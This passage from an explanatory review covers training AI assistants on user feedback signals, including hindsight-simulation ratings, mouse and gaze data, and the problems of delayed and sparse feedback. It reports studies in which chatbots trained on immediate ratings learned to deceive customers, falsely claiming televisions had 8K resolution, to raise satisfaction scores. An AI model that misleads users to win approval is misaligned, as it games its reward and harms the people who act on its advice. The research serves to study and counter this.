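The team then trained a model to make approved work more likely and criticised work less likely, while learning from the neutral parts as ordinary text. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated the same conversations without using the feedback. On an internal benchmark, the share of solved tasks rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. When the criticised work was left out instead, the average score on three public benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a criticised attempt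 still contains many sensible steps.

SWE-bench runs tests on the finished code, so this is good evidence that users' reactions can improve correctness. Much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results may be because the users were engineers, who had often run the code before they replied. Some of their "complaints" were error messages pasted into the chat, and people who ask for medical or legal advice don't get that kind of feedback to pass on.

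The fairness label can't correct for undeserved approval. If an engineer accepts code with a hidden bug and moves on, the reply looks like satisfaction, and the conversation contains nothing the labelling model could use to tell otherwise. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90% within eight, so a fault that appears later is unlikely to show up in a reply.

### Ratings after the consequences

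Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

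Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of them is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure of this, they expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot admits that none is suitable, they expect 0. The lie therefore scores 0.8 points higher than the honest answer if the customer rates it immediately, but 1 point lower if they rate it after buying the television and finding that it isn't 8K.

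Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in a setting much like this one, as well as on restaurant recommendations and course advice. The chatbot could see every product's features, while customers had to ask. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied during training, but the real value of their choices fell. One of these chatbots told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

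Real people took part only in the evaluation. The researchers assigned each of 200 participants to shop with one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants rated the service straight away. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
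|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The benefit of hindsight training also carried over to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

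The shopping task suits the method unusually well because each customer had one clear requirement and the simulator could look up whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. They also argue that the method works even if the simulated outcomes are based on the chatbot's own beliefs, because nothing it tells the customer can change the simulation. This removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't correct honest mistakes. For example, a model that wrongly believes the backup command deletes old files would simulate a shop that runs without trouble.

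### Mouse movements and gaze

Copies are a weak signal, so another approach is to collect richer data while people read. In their mouse and gaze study, Chang and colleagues found that people tend to spend longer on responses they like and read further into them. Most of the benefit came from mouse data. Training on preferences predicted from text and mouse data raised the models' scores by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. Adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

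These signals exist for every response that someone reads, including advice with nothing to copy, but they record the reader's reaction before the reader has acted on the response. The workers asked about topics they did not know well, so they would have struggled to spot errors even when reading closely. Chang and colleagues also warn that companies could use such methods to track people without their consent. Their reward model can score a response only if it has a record of someone reading it.

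### The backup command in each log

The faulty command shows how much the early signals differ from the eventual outcome. The shop owner might copy it, confirm the next morning that a backup exists, and forget about it until the disk fills up.

| Signal | When it is available | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Within seconds | A copy, so full reward |
| Mouse and gaze | During reading | Perhaps a close reading, which counts in the command's favour |
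| Edit cost | When the owner installs the command | No changes, so a perfect score |
| Coactive learning | When the owner installs the command | No edited version, so no update |
| Next message | Within minutes | Thanks, a new request or silence |
| Persistence for a day | The next day | Still in place, so full reward |
| Persistence for two months | After two months | Replaced, so no reward |
| Simulated hindsight | During training | A penalty only if the simulation runs past the first week and reproduces the fault |

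A correct command would produce the same records for the first week. If it is as convenient as the faulty one, the early signals give the assistant no reason to prefer either.

When the disk fills up, the owner may well return to the assistant for help, probably in a new conversation. Unless the developer links that conversation to the one from a month earlier, the complaint provides no evidence about the original command. The assistant may then supply a command that clears the disk, which the owner copies. A simple copy log would record both commands as successes, even though the first was a mistake.

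### Delay, sparsity and validity

Later signals can reflect more of what the user gained or lost, but they take longer to arrive and there are fewer of them.

Delay matters most to companies that update their models quickly. At its fastest, Cursor releases a new version every five hours, so a fault that appears after 30 days comes from a model more than 140 versions old. Training that requires reactions to the current model can't use that fault directly, but a reward model can still learn from it if newer models make similar mistakes.

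Feedback is already sparse in the user's next message. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, used a language model to label about 239,000 user turns from WildChat as criticism (14%), praise (1%) or neutral (85%). Failures that appear later are much rarer in the data. Suppose users copy 10,000 commands, 1% of them fail after a month, and the developer receives a report that identifies the command for one failure in ten. The log then contains 10,000 copies and 10 late failures.

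Ten examples could still be useful. A reward model that reads the commands might learn from them that a deletion rule has to match the names of the files, and then give lower scores to responses with similar mistakes that nobody reported. It would learn this much less reliably than it would learn to favour code blocks, for which it would have thousands of examples.

Naous and colleagues try to fill in the missing reactions by training a simulated user that privately rates the assistant at every turn, even when its next message contains no praise or complaint. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained with a separate judge, with less than half the computation. The researchers deliberately limited the simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could observe, which makes the simulation more realistic but means the ratings won't reflect anything real users miss.

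Simulated hindsight avoids both the delay and the sparsity, since a developer can generate as many outcomes as its budget allows, but its validity depends on the information available to the simulator. *The Verification Horizon* describes a similar trade-off among ways of checking code. It argues that most achieve only two of three aims: being practical at scale, reflecting what the user wanted, and remaining reliable when a model is optimised to score well. It calls users the most faithful judges, which is reasonable for failures they can see.

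Users never learn of some harms. In Liang and colleagues' study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly told that no product was suitable would have left without learning of the mistake. Someone who opens a folder to every user on a server may never find out who read the passwords in it, and the people whose passwords they were did not take part in the conversation. Waiting longer for the user's reaction doesn't help when the user doesn't know about the harm.

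To find such harms, developers need a check that doesn't depend on users noticing them. For example, they could run the backup command on a test server, move the clock forward ten days and see whether the oldest file is gone.
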